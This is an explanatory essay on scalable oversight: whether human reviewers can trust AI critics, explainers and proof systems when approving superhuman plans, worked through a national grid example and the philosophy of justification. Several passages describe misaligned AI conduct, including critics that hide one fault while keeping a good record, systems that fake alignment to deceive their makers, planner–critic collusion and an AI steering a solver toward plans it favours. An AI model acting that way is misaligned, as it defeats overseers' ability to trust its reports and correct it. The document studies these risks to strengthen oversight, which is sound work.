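# Trusting the AI systems that help humans review superhuman plans

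## Why reviewing a superhuman plan takes AI help

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how humans or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable ones. In one of its standard problems, an AI system (the planner) produces a plan, and a person or group (the reviewer) must decide whether to approve it. When the reviewer can't judge the plan unaided, the usual proposal is to add more AI systems. One might explain the plan, and another might search it for faults. A checker is any program or AI system whose verdict the reviewer relies on, and a critic is an AI model used as a checker to find and explain faults. Researchers disagree about whether checkers make an approval safer or only change which system the reviewer has to trust.

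### How a trained system can end up with the wrong aims

Engineers write the procedure that trains a modern AI system, but they don't program its abilities directly. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a simplified account in which a developer builds a large computer, uses it to train a model on a very large body of data, and then draws out particular abilities by other means. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Later stages adjust the parameters further. In finetuning, the developer trains the network on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the network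 produces outputs, a human rater or an automatic rule scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of output more frequent.

Nobody decides in advance what abilities training will produce. OpenAI reports that a model began solving open problems in mathematics, one after another, once its log-perplexity (a measure of the average error in predicting the next token) had fallen to about 0.76. It was not clear beforehand that the ability would appear at that level.

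The worry about aims also arises because training corrects a network according to its outputs, whatever internal process produces them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection optimised our ancestors only for spreading their genes, yet it produced creatures who want many other things and who invented contraception. He adds that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but a system with the wrong aim may behave just as its makers hoped in every training case, leaving nothing to correct. Human raters make the problem worse because their mistakes are systematic. An output that fools a rater earns the same score as one that deserves it, so training can reward a system for fooling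 raters. A gap between a system's aims and its makers' intentions is usually called misalignment.

Yudkowsky grants that evolution is a single case, and not everyone accepts his account of what training produces. Eric Drexler argues in *Role Architectures* (2023) that training on prediction gives a language model no preference about the state of the world, and that such a model takes its goals from the prompt. But he concedes that reinforcement learning from human ratings could create strong and perverse preferences, and that language models readily play the deceptive, power-seeking machines described in their training text. On either view, a reviewer cannot infer a planner's aims from its record of good behaviour, and even a planner with no aims of its own can be wrong.

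### A plan that people can read but not judge

At a government's request, an AI system might draw up a 40,000-page plan to rebuild the country's electricity grid, covering new lines, substations, control software and the order in which crews should switch everything over. At two minutes a page, one engineer would need more than 1,300 hours to read it. A hundred engineers could share the reading and finish within two working days, so length alone doesn't prevent people from reviewing the plan. A plan is superhuman when its success depends on facts or inferences that no reviewer has. People can then read every page and still be unable to tell what will happen when the plan is carried out.

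Suppose one step of the plan prescribes new settings for the protective relays at 600 substations. These relays disconnect a line when something goes wrong on it, such as the current climbing too high. Each setting is within the normal range, but on a very cold evening with one large interconnector out of service, the settings together would disconnect line after line until the whole country lost power. The planner may have missed this combination of events, or the step may serve an unintended aim it acquired in training. The written plan would look the same in either case. The engineers also can't reject every step they find unfamiliar, because the settings may rest on an analysis of the grid that no engineer has ever made but that could be correct, and such analyses are the reason for commissioning the plan from an AI system.

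Yudkowsky argues that human checking cannot work for the plans that matter most. These are plans for what he calls a pivotal act, one large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. He writes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once people have checked it. If people could already perform such an act, he reasons, they would not need the AI. The plan must therefore draw on something people do not know, at the very least that this sequence of actions leads to that result, so reviewers who judge it from their own knowledge cannot work out everything it will do. He adds that if a person can fully trace the effects of an AI's actions before it acts, that AI is much weaker than humans in that domain. He gives the example of someone in the thirteenth century who studies the complete design of an air conditioner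 and still does not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on regularities of nature that nobody had yet discovered.

A new electricity grid is not a pivotal act, so the claim in its strict form does not apply to the 40,000 pages. Two neighbouring items on Yudkowsky's list are not limited to pivotal acts, and both apply to the relays. First, people cannot go through all the options that a more capable system has searched. Second, a plan takes effect in the real world, which nobody fully understands, so inspecting the plan does not settle whether its consequences will be good.

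Still, the argument shows only that reviewers cannot foresee *all* the results of a plan from what they knew *before* they began. Engineers approve bridges without foreseeing all the results. They need to rule out the serious harms, which is a smaller task, though not an easy one when the harm would come from a rare combination of events. Reviewers can also learn during a review. The thirteenth-century reader who could not understand the design could have held a hand in front of the machine and felt that the air comes out cold. That test would not have shown whether the machine was also leaking something poisonous, so the reader would have wanted help from someone who understood refrigerants.

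### Drexler's open agency

The reply to Yudkowsky is that assistants can supply what the reviewer lacks, and they have to be AI systems because no human expert has it either. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes an organisation built on this idea and contrasts it with the older picture of advanced AI as one agent that holds its own goals, plans in private and then acts. In an open agency, people prompt several generative models with a goal. The models produce many different plans, most of which are discarded. Other models, as diverse and independent as possible, compare and evaluate the plans, and people choose among them. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, within budgets and deadlines, while further models monitor the results and people revise the plan. Drexler's examples of suitable work are building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing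 a drug, and a national grid fits well among them.

Drexler notes that these are roles, which can be assigned to systems in different ways. One very capable model could in principle fill every role under different prompts. Separating the roles means that plans have to exist outside the planner. An agent that did not write the plan must be able to carry it out, so the plan has to be in a form that other machines and, with some caveats, people can interpret. Reviewers can reasonably reject a plan that is poorly explained.

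*Role Architectures* assumes language models that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes, and it relies for safety on keeping the stakes of any one proposal, evaluation or action low. That is sensible for much of the grid plan, because crews can convert one district and watch it for a winter before continuing. The relay flaw is harder to handle this way because it does no harm until most of the 600 substations have their new settings. By then, it may be too late to keep the damage small by stopping.

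In Drexler's scheme, people make the choice, and AI systems evaluate and explain the plans. How much this leaves to people depends on the plan. Commenters on Drexler's post debated this using a case in which AI systems use nanotechnology to reverse ageing. One commenter defending the scheme said that the machine instructions might run to terabytes, that humans could not check any of them, and that they "need to have other AIs do it".

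### What the help would look like

For the grid plan, an assistant that explains would describe in ordinary engineering language what each group of settings in the relay chapter is for, and list the facts about the grid that the settings depend on. This addresses Yudkowsky's gap directly, because the assistant supplies the missing facts. But the engineers then know the chapter largely through the explanation, and an explanation that omits the cold evening reads as smoothly as a complete one.

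A critic has the opposite job. It looks for a way the plan could fail and describes it specifically, such as which relays would disconnect which lines, and in what order, if a particular interconnector were out of service at a particular level of demand. Engineers then have a few dozen pages to check instead of 40,000, and they can do that with their own tools. A critic that reports no flaw is far less informative, because we would expect the same result whether the plan was sound or the critic had missed or passed over a flaw.

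Assistants can also split the plan into questions small enough for one engineer to settle in an afternoon, such as whether a particular line can carry a given load without overheating, and then combine the answers. This method can miss the problem with the relays, because each of the 600 settings passes when an engineer checks it alone. Someone has to think of asking about all of them together. If an AI system draws up the list of questions, the reviewer depends on that list being complete.

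Or the reviewer can have the plan tested. An assistant could simulate the new grid through thousands of winters with different equipment out of service, or the government could rebuild the grid in one province first and wait to see how it performs. A working province is better evidence than any model's assessment of the plan, but the combination of cold and missing equipment that would make the grid fail may not occur there for twenty years, and one province cannot show what happens when the whole country has the new settings. A simulation can test the plan against rare events much sooner, provided that it represents the relays correctly and includes the conditions that would cause the failure. For a grid that no engineer fully understands, AI systems would probably have written much of the simulator too.

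Each kind of help can catch the flaw, but each leaves the reviewer with some unverified trust, meaning reliance on a system's output that the reviewer can't independently confirm. This raises the objection that every checker needs its own checker, known as the trust regress. A reviewer might also fear that the planner and its critics would collude, although Drexler has argued that people can use very capable systems without this happening.

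### The arrangement in use

Programmers already use a modest version of this. Google's coding agent, Jules, takes a user's description of a task, draws up a plan, and then writes the code. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that the user sees the plan's steps and assumptions in plain language, can ask for changes, and clicks to approve it. If the user navigates away, Jules eventually approves its own plan on a timer. Google's *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* presents an earlier feature, a critic that challenges every proposed code change in a single pass over the finished code before Jules completes the task.

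On 26 January 2026, Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* announced a second agent for Jules. Before Jules runs any code, this critic reviews and refines every plan that needs no human intervention, so it is the only reviewer those plans have. Google reports that the critic reduced task failures by 9.5%. The announcement doesn't give a base rate, but if the reduction is relative, a failure rate of 20% would fall to about 18%. The figure doesn't measure how often the critic passes a harmful plan (its miss rate), and a critic could reduce task failures considerably without lowering its miss rate.

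The volume of AI output puts pressure on humans to hand over review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which develops Claude, because Claude was producing so much code. In September the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which included an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

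Those ratings came from Claude. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that researchers sampled a fifth of Anthropic's activities each week in July 2026, and an agent built on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. So a Claude model judged how much of the work Claude models had taken over. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company itself lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the risks of such measurements. The 26% figure may well be about right, but a member of the public who wants to know how much AI research is now led by AI is relying on an AI system for the answer.

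Anthropic's oversight of its agents works in a similar way. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 reach a human. AI systems or other software therefore choose which one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts a human reviews.

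Outside evaluators can take over some of the checking from the company's own models. METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems, examined the same subject with extensive access to the company and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR describes the removed evidence in general terms, and readers have to trust METR about the rest.

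## The regress argument, premise by premise

The objection that every checker needs a checker of its own is easier to assess as four numbered premises:

1. The reviewer cannot check the plan unaided.
2. An approval based on a checker's report is only as good as the report.
3. The reviewer cannot check the report unaided either.
4. Relying on an unchecked report is the same kind of trust as relying on the planner.

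If all four premises are true, a reviewer who approves a plan because a checker passed it is only trusting the checker instead of the planner. Adding a second checker to evaluate the first doesn't help, because the reviewer can't check the second checker's report either.

### The premises applied to the grid

Almost everyone accepts premise 1, since a reviewer who could check the plan alone would not need a checker. The premise doesn't hold for every part of a plan, though. In the grid plan, an engineer can confirm unaided that a site has room for a new transformer, but no engineer can confirm how the relay settings will work together. The argument therefore applies where the danger comes from many steps interacting, and it gives no reason to doubt the parts that people can check.

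Premise 2 is true if it means that a careless report makes for a careless approval, but false if it means that an imperfect report is worthless. Suppose that one grid plan in ten has a fatal flaw, and that a critic catches four out of five such flaws and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 plans, the critic catches eight of the ten flawed ones and passes the other 92, two of which are flawed. The chance that a passed plan is fatally flawed is therefore about 2%, down from 10% without the critic, even though the critic misses 20% of the flaws. But the engineers need a reason to believe that the critic catches four out of five. If it catches none, every plan passes and the risk is still 10%.

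Premise 3 is false when the critic's report names a specific fault, because engineers can test for that fault themselves. But approval rests on reports that the critic found no faults, and the premise is usually true of those reports. A critic can sometimes support its verdict with evidence, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify. However, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) acknowledges that people must then trust the specification, which states what the proof has to establish.

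Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. In one sense it follows from premise 3, because relying on any report that one can't confirm is unverified trust, whoever wrote it. But the argument works only if the reviewer also has no better reason to rely on the checker than on the planner, and that may well be false. The critic might be a smaller and better understood model, or another company might have trained it. Its task is also different, since it has to find only one evening when the relay settings fail, whereas the planner had to design settings that work every evening.

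A checker can also have less power to do harm than the system it checks. Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* rejects schemes that depend on one AI overseeing another, arguing that nobody could notice and correct the overseer's errors. A commenter replied by suggesting an overseer that can only signal for the other system to be shut down. If this overseer fails, people are no worse off than without it, unless having it led them to take larger risks. That exception normally applies to the grid plan, since a government that would never have approved the plan without a critic is taking a larger risk because of the critic.

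### Competence and honesty

In premise 4, "trust" covers both competence and honesty. The engineers need the critic to be competent enough to notice the relay flaw and honest enough to report it.

An incompetent critic misses flaws because they are hard to see. Engineers can estimate how often this happens by hiding known flaws in old plans, and the estimate should hold for a new plan as long as its flaws are no harder to find. A second critic helps if it struggles with different flaws. So if competence is the only worry, each added checker can reduce the remaining risk, and the reviewer can stop when the risk is small enough. This doesn't work if a flaw is too hard for all the critics to find, and we should most expect such flaws in superhuman plans.

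A dishonest critic can choose which faults to hide, so it could accurately report 999 faults, earn an excellent record, and stay silent about the relay settings. The reviewer could then learn nothing from its average performance about the case that matters. Yudkowsky adds, in the list MIRI published, that many problems of very capable systems will not show up in weaker ones. His example is a system that deliberately looks more aligned to deceive its programmers. If he is right, a critic's honesty in early, low-stakes reviews is poor evidence of its honesty later. The reviewer also cannot count on a second critic to lower the risk, since both may have the same reason to keep quiet.

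Honesty, by contrast, doesn't require ability. A pocket calculator can't set out to mislead its user, and a small model may be too weak to plan a deception. It is hard to get both ability and honesty from one system, because the models able to find the relay flaw are likely to be the ones whose honesty is hardest to establish. In an informal exchange posted by Eli, who defends using weaker AI systems to align stronger ones, Wentworth granted that weak systems can give some help with safety research but doubted that systems too weak to be frightening could help *enough*. A reviewer who wants to use only simple checkers has to answer the same doubt.

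### The regress of justification

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about a regress with the same structure, in which a belief rests on a reason and that reason needs a reason of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* presents a principle that generates the regress. To be justified in believing one thing on the basis of another, a person needs justification both for the evidence and for thinking that the evidence makes the conclusion probable. Someone who predicts a friend's early death from a short line on the friend's palm can see the line but has no reason to think that palm lines are related to length of life.

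The engineers are in much the same position as the palm reader. They know that the critic's report lists no faults, but they have no reason to think that such a report makes the plan likely to be safe. The trust regress therefore depends on the demand to justify the *link* between evidence and conclusion, and many philosophers think that demand is too strong.

Reliabilists, most famously Alvin Goldman, reject this premise outright. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know this about the process, so long as nothing gives reason to doubt it. Engineers who relied on an excellent critic would then be justified even if they could say nothing in its favour. This doesn't much help a government choose between an excellent critic and a useless one that look alike. Still, reliabilism separates whether an approval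 is safe, which depends on how reliable the checker is, from whether the reviewer can defend it, which depends on the reasons available. The regress argument treats these as one question.

If every belief needs a reason, the reasons must go on for ever, go in a circle, or stop. Klein's *Infinitism* quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who thought that none of these could support a belief and recommended suspending judgement. A government that took his advice would in effect be deciding to leave the old grid running, which could be dangerous.

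Klein accepts the endless chain. According to infinitism, every reason can be questioned further, but each one a person gives still adds some support. Critics object that finite minds can't complete an infinite series, and that if every reason only passes on support from the next, nothing explains where the support began. Infinitists answer that people already have infinitely many justified beliefs, for example that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 1, and so on, but a reviewer doesn't have infinitely many checkers. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint that credits Yampolskiy (2017) with identifying the "verifier regress", argues that adding overseers can never complete the verification. In a finite tower of overseers, nobody has certified the one at the top, and an infinite tower never reaches a certified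 base. The argument relies on undecidability, the mathematical fact that for some questions about programs no procedure gives the right answer in every case. That rules out a universal method of certification but not good evidence about one critic and one grid, just as engineers can verify particular programs although no method verifies them all.

Plan review would be circular if one company cited its critic's agreement with the planner as proof that the critic was good, and another cited the critic's approval as proof that the planner was good. Coherentists don't defend circles of that kind. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that for Laurence BonJour, justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, which is justified because the beliefs fit together. Coherentism is often compared to court testimony, where several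 witnesses who agree can settle a case that none could settle alone. The obvious objection is that a story can be coherent without having any connection to reality. A planner and a critic that had learned the same faulty model of the relays would agree even when both were wrong.

C. I. Lewis held that agreement among witnesses counts for nothing unless each witness has some credibility of their own, as *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* documents. *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston 2021) describes later theorems that philosophers have taken to support the same conclusion, though the theorems hold only under certain conditions. With the grid figures, for example, a critic that passes flawed plans as readily as sound ones leaves the risk at 10%, and so would fifty such critics that worked separately and all agreed.

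Foundationalists think the reasons stop at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, such as the belief that one has a headache. For the engineers, the nearest equivalents are a meter reading they took themselves or a calculation they can do on paper. Aristotle complained that people who demand a reason for everything show by their actions that they don't mean it. Engineers, too, rely every day on instruments they have never taken apart.

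Klein replies that any stopping point invites a question. He imagines a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who holds that beliefs formed on a Wednesday need no further support. We would want to know why being formed on a Wednesday should make a belief more likely to be true. If a government stops at a particular critic because a different company trained it, we would likewise want to know why that should make the critic more likely to be right. For Klein this shows that the regress continues. That seems right, but the new question is more useful, because people don't need to understand the relays to investigate whether critics from different companies make different mistakes.

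### What a novice can learn about an expert

Laypeople already have this problem with human experts. The philosopher John Hardwig described their reliance on experts as necessarily blind. Goldman (2001) disagreed in *Experts*, and asked how novices who remain novices could have good reason to believe one of two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, appraisals by "meta-experts" (which include degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Levy (2024) objects to all five in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. Goldman and Levy are writing about people, and some of these kinds of evidence are more reliable when the experts are AI critics, while others are less reliable.

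An expert's argument consists mostly of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice can't establish. The novice may then have to judge the experts by their performance, such as whether one has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warns that a polished performance can mislead, and Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outperform genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. Performance is even weaker evidence when the critic is an AI, because a language model produces fluent answers whether or not it is right. An argument is still good evidence when it reduces to something the novice can check, such as a calculation that an engineer can repeat.

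Goldman's treatment of numbers is more exact. Let H be the claim that the plan is safe, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe H. The weight of X's opinion is the ratio

P(X believes H, given that H is true) / P(X believes H, given that H is false).

Y's agreement multiplies that weight by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

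If X is a guru and Y a blind follower, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, and Y adds nothing. The same is true of any Y who is as likely to agree with X's errors as with X's true beliefs. The critic in the grid example passes every sound plan and one flawed plan in five, so its approval has a weight of 5. A second critic that missed flaws at the same rate but independently would multiply this weight by another 5, reducing the risk from about 2% to under 0.5%. A copy of the first critic that missed exactly the same flaws would leave the risk at about 2%.

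Levy objects that it takes expertise to judge whether experts are independent enough. Scientists often properly rely on one another, and those who dispute a consensus can always call it groupthink. The reviewer of AI critics is better off than Levy's novice. Few human experts would agree to be tested for independence, but engineers can give both AI critics the same flawed plans and count how often they miss the same flaws.

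Appraisals by meta-experts don't transfer well to AI critics. Levy objects that a novice who can't tell which experts to trust can't tell which meta-experts to trust either. The same trust regress arises with AI critics, especially when the evaluator uses AI models to do the grading.

Evidence about interests carries over in part to AI critics. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reviewer can similarly ask whether the company that sells the planner also supplied the critic. Levy notes that each side of a dispute can usually accuse the other of having such interests, as when climate sceptics claim that climate scientists have financial motives. An AI critic may also have acquired aims of its own in training, which no register of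 interests would list.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone can check a prediction that only an expert could make, such as the date of an eclipse, when the day comes. Levy answers with the example of a car mechanic. A driver can tell that the new brake pads work, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if a critic recommends changes to forty relays and no blackout follows, the engineers can't tell whether the changes were needed.

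Levy concludes that Goldman's evidence can extend trust but can't create it. People who trust universities trust experts with university degrees, while people who trust unreliable institutions apply the same tests just as carefully and end up with unreliable experts. This is a strong objection to anyone who hopes to begin with no trust at all. It is weaker against reviewers of AI critics, because they can experiment on the critics. They can copy a critic, ask it the same question a thousand times, and plant flaws in the plans it reads. Such experiments reveal a good deal about a critic's competence but less about its honesty. Human experts may have the advantage on honesty, because they have licences and reputations to lose.

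### Which premise each proposal denies

The main proposals for ending the regress reject either premise 3, that the reviewer can't check the report, or premise 4, that relying on the report is the same kind of trust as relying on the planner. They accept premise 1, that the reviewer can't check the plan unaided, and don't need to reject premise 2, that an approval is only as good as the report behind it.

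| Proposal | Premise denied | Why the premise would be false |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable evidence | 3 | The checker supplies a proof or a worked example of failure that the reviewer can confirm without trusting it. |
| Chain of checkers, each vouching for a stronger one | 3, for the first checker | People can check the weakest checker themselves, and the chain passes that assurance upwards. |
| Debate between two AI systems | 3 | Each side attacks the other's claims until the dispute turns on a point that the reviewer can judge. |
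| Separately trained critics | 4 | Critics that make different mistakes seldom miss the same flaw. |
| Narrow tasks | 4, for honesty | A critic that answers only a small question has less reason to mislead. |
| Testing on cases with known answers | 4, mainly for competence | The reviewer has a measured miss rate for the checker. |
| Simpler checkers | 4 | People understand the checker better than they understand the planner. |

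## Evidence a reviewer can check without trusting its source

Someone can prove that 8,051 is not a prime number by supplying two factors, 83 and 97. Anyone with a pocket calculator can multiply them and get 8,051. It doesn't matter whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a liar or a machine with its own aims, because multiplying them would reveal a wrong pair. This ends the trust regress, since the reviewer has to trust only the calculator and not the source.

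In computer science, a certificate is evidence that a reviewer can check without trusting its source. It lets a weak checker confirm an answer that may have been very hard to find. A solved sudoku is a certificate, and so are the factors of a number hundreds of digits long. A laptop can multiply the factors in a fraction of a second, even if finding them took years.

In the grid example, a critic that names one cold evening on which the relays would black out the country has supplied a certificate that the plan is flawed. But approval depends on the opposite claim, that *no* evening causes a blackout, and no single example can establish that. Engineers could run every case if there were only a few hundred, but 30 pieces of equipment that may each be in or out of service give more than a billion combinations, even without counting differences in the weather.

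### Proofs that a small program can check

A proof can cover more cases than anyone could test. For example, a schoolchild can prove in a few lines that (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² for infinitely many pairs of numbers. In a formal proof, the author writes the statement and every step in a strict language, and each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. Lean, one such language, comes with a small program called the kernel that checks each step against the rules. Checking ten million steps takes longer than checking ten, but it requires no more insight. If the author writes a minus sign where a plus belongs, a later step no longer follows and the kernel rejects the proof.

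*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that do scientific research. It treats formal proof as the purest case of built-in checking, because no language model judges the result. It contrasts this with ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

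OpenAI's recent mathematics includes both kinds of result. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that about half the results were published without full verification.

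The kernel catches mistakes such as sign errors. Neither Mint nor Fakti.bg reports whether the withdrawn manuscripts had Lean versions, though, so the episode doesn't give error rates for manuscripts with and without them. But if a result has a complete Lean proof, a mathematician can read the formal statement, run the kernel and accept the result without following the argument. Otherwise the mathematician has to follow the argument or trust someone who has. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes OpenAI's warning that unformalised results could contain issues. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had already acknowledged in February that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

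Formal checking also leaves some questions unanswered, including whether a proof's ideas are new. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an earlier set of results. The model had formalised every argument in Lean. OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, but experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

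### Random questions that expose a false claim

Some claims have no obvious certificate, but a reviewer can still test them by asking questions. Suppose an AI system claims that two diagrams of 50 substations have different layouts, meaning that no renaming of the substations would turn one diagram into the other (mathematicians call this graph non-isomorphism). A renaming that worked would disprove the claim, but there are far too many renamings to prove it by trying them all.

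An engineer can toss a coin in private to choose one of the two diagrams, shuffle its substation names at random, show the shuffled copy to the AI system and ask which diagram it came from. If the layouts differ, a capable enough system can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either diagram, so even a superhuman system can only guess. A false claim that the layouts differ therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and *k* rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and about one in a million for twenty.

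The engineer never learns how the layouts differ and never looks inside the system. But the coin toss has to stay secret, because a system that could see it would pass every round even if its claim were false.

This procedure is an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it. In the classical theory, which Goldwasser and colleagues set out in 1989, the verifier is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the algorithm with a person, who can make mistakes.

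In their protocol, the claim stays fixed while the person asks for details and checks them. One failed check means rejection, and so does running out of rounds. Each passed check adds to a running total of evidence, and the person accepts when the total is high enough. Questions that only ask for clarification add nothing to it. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

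1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The total starts at 1, and each pass divides it by this number. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, the person accepts the claim only once the total reaches 20. If *q* is 1/2 and the person never errs, each pass doubles the total, so five passes are enough. If the person is right only 90% of the time, six are needed.

More rounds also create more chances to reject a true claim. By the second theorem, an honest prover's chance of success with a true claim is at least the probability that every answer is adequate and the person does every check correctly. Even with perfect answers, a person who is right 90% of the time gets through six checks without a mistake only about 53% of the time. So a reviewer who makes mistakes can be well protected against false claims and still reject many true ones.

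Zhang and colleagues show the benefit of small checks with a claim about the product of two 20-by-20 matrices (tables of numbers). Instead of multiplying the matrices in full, a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones. If any entry in the claimed product is wrong, the two sides disagree at least half the time. In their example, five such checks keep the chance of accepting a false product to about 3.3% and accept a true one at least 91% of the time. Full multiplication would be exact if done correctly, but the person may make a mistake, so the upper bound on false acceptance is 6.2%. The comparison depends on how tiring they assume the full multiplication to be. When they halve the assumed fatigue, full multiplication also meets their targets for both false and true products.

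Random checks are much weaker when an error stays in one place. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If a single requirement fails, a random draw selects it only one time in a hundred. A person who is right 90% of the time would need 332 passed checks to reach the 5% target. Going through all 100 requirements once would settle the matter if the person made no mistakes. If the relay flaw causes the blackout in only one operating condition in a million, engineers who test conditions at random need about three million passes for the same assurance.

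The guarantees hold for every prover strategy only if *q* also holds for every prover strategy. This is why the organiser in the schedule example writes the list of requirements before the conversation begins. The claim also needs a definite truth value. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks, so every value of *c* in the paper is an assumption.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model, the prover, defended an answer and another, the verifier, questioned it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were right 93.5% of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted them without revision, and 51.1% of the time otherwise. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the same verifier accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1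 Pro as verifier, 37% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones were accepted unchanged. None of the verifiers used checks with a known *q*, so these runs measure how well one model questions another and don't test the theorems. They suggest that conversation alone is poor protection against wrong answers when the questions are too hard for the verifier.

### Untrusted AI inside a trusted solver

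An AI system can also help find a proof without anyone having to trust the system. David Dalrymple (davidad), who has directed a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), makes this point in a question-and-answer thread under his proposal, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wants to use algorithms, such as branch and bound, whose speed depends on clever guesses but whose correctness does not.

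Suppose a power line can safely carry 100 megawatts, and engineers want proof that its load stays below that on every evening in some range of conditions. The solver has a trusted formula that gives a ceiling the load cannot exceed on any evening in a given set. The ceiling for the whole range is 130 megawatts, which doesn't show whether the line is safe, because the true load may be well below the ceiling. The solver splits the range into mild evenings, with a ceiling of 95, and cold ones, with a ceiling of 115. This proves that the line is safe on mild evenings. The solver then splits the cold evenings by level of demand and gets ceilings of 97 and 99. The mild evenings and the two cold sets cover the whole range, and all three ceilings are below 100, so the line is safe on every evening.

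The AI system only suggests where to split. If it suggests splitting by day of the week, both ceilings may stay at 130 and the computation is wasted. But no suggestion can make the formula return a ceiling below the true load, so a malicious system can't forge a proof, though it can delay one. If the ceilings never get low enough, the plan doesn't go ahead, which davidad regards as a failure but not a disaster.

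The AI system still has some influence. It could guide the solver well on plans it favours and badly on the rest, so that only the favoured plans reach the reviewer in time. Those plans would all still meet the formal requirement, but this influence matters if the requirement allows harmful plans.

### What the reviewer still has to trust

It is easy to produce a valid proof of the wrong statement by accident. In 2022 a Lean user noticed a typo in an algebra problem that OpenAI had published with a machine-written proof. The formal version of the problem gave the function *f* the formula meant for another function, *g*. Polu (2022), replying for OpenAI, agreed that the mistake had made the problem much easier, but said the proof was still valid for the statement as written.

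The grid plan could fail in the same way. Suppose the engineers specify that a relay must disconnect its line whenever the current is too high, and never otherwise. All 600 relays could provably meet this requirement during the blackout. Each time one disconnects an overloaded line, the current shifts to the next line and overloads it, so the next relay correctly disconnects that line too. The specification should have ruled out this cascade, but the engineers could not have found the omission with a proof checker.

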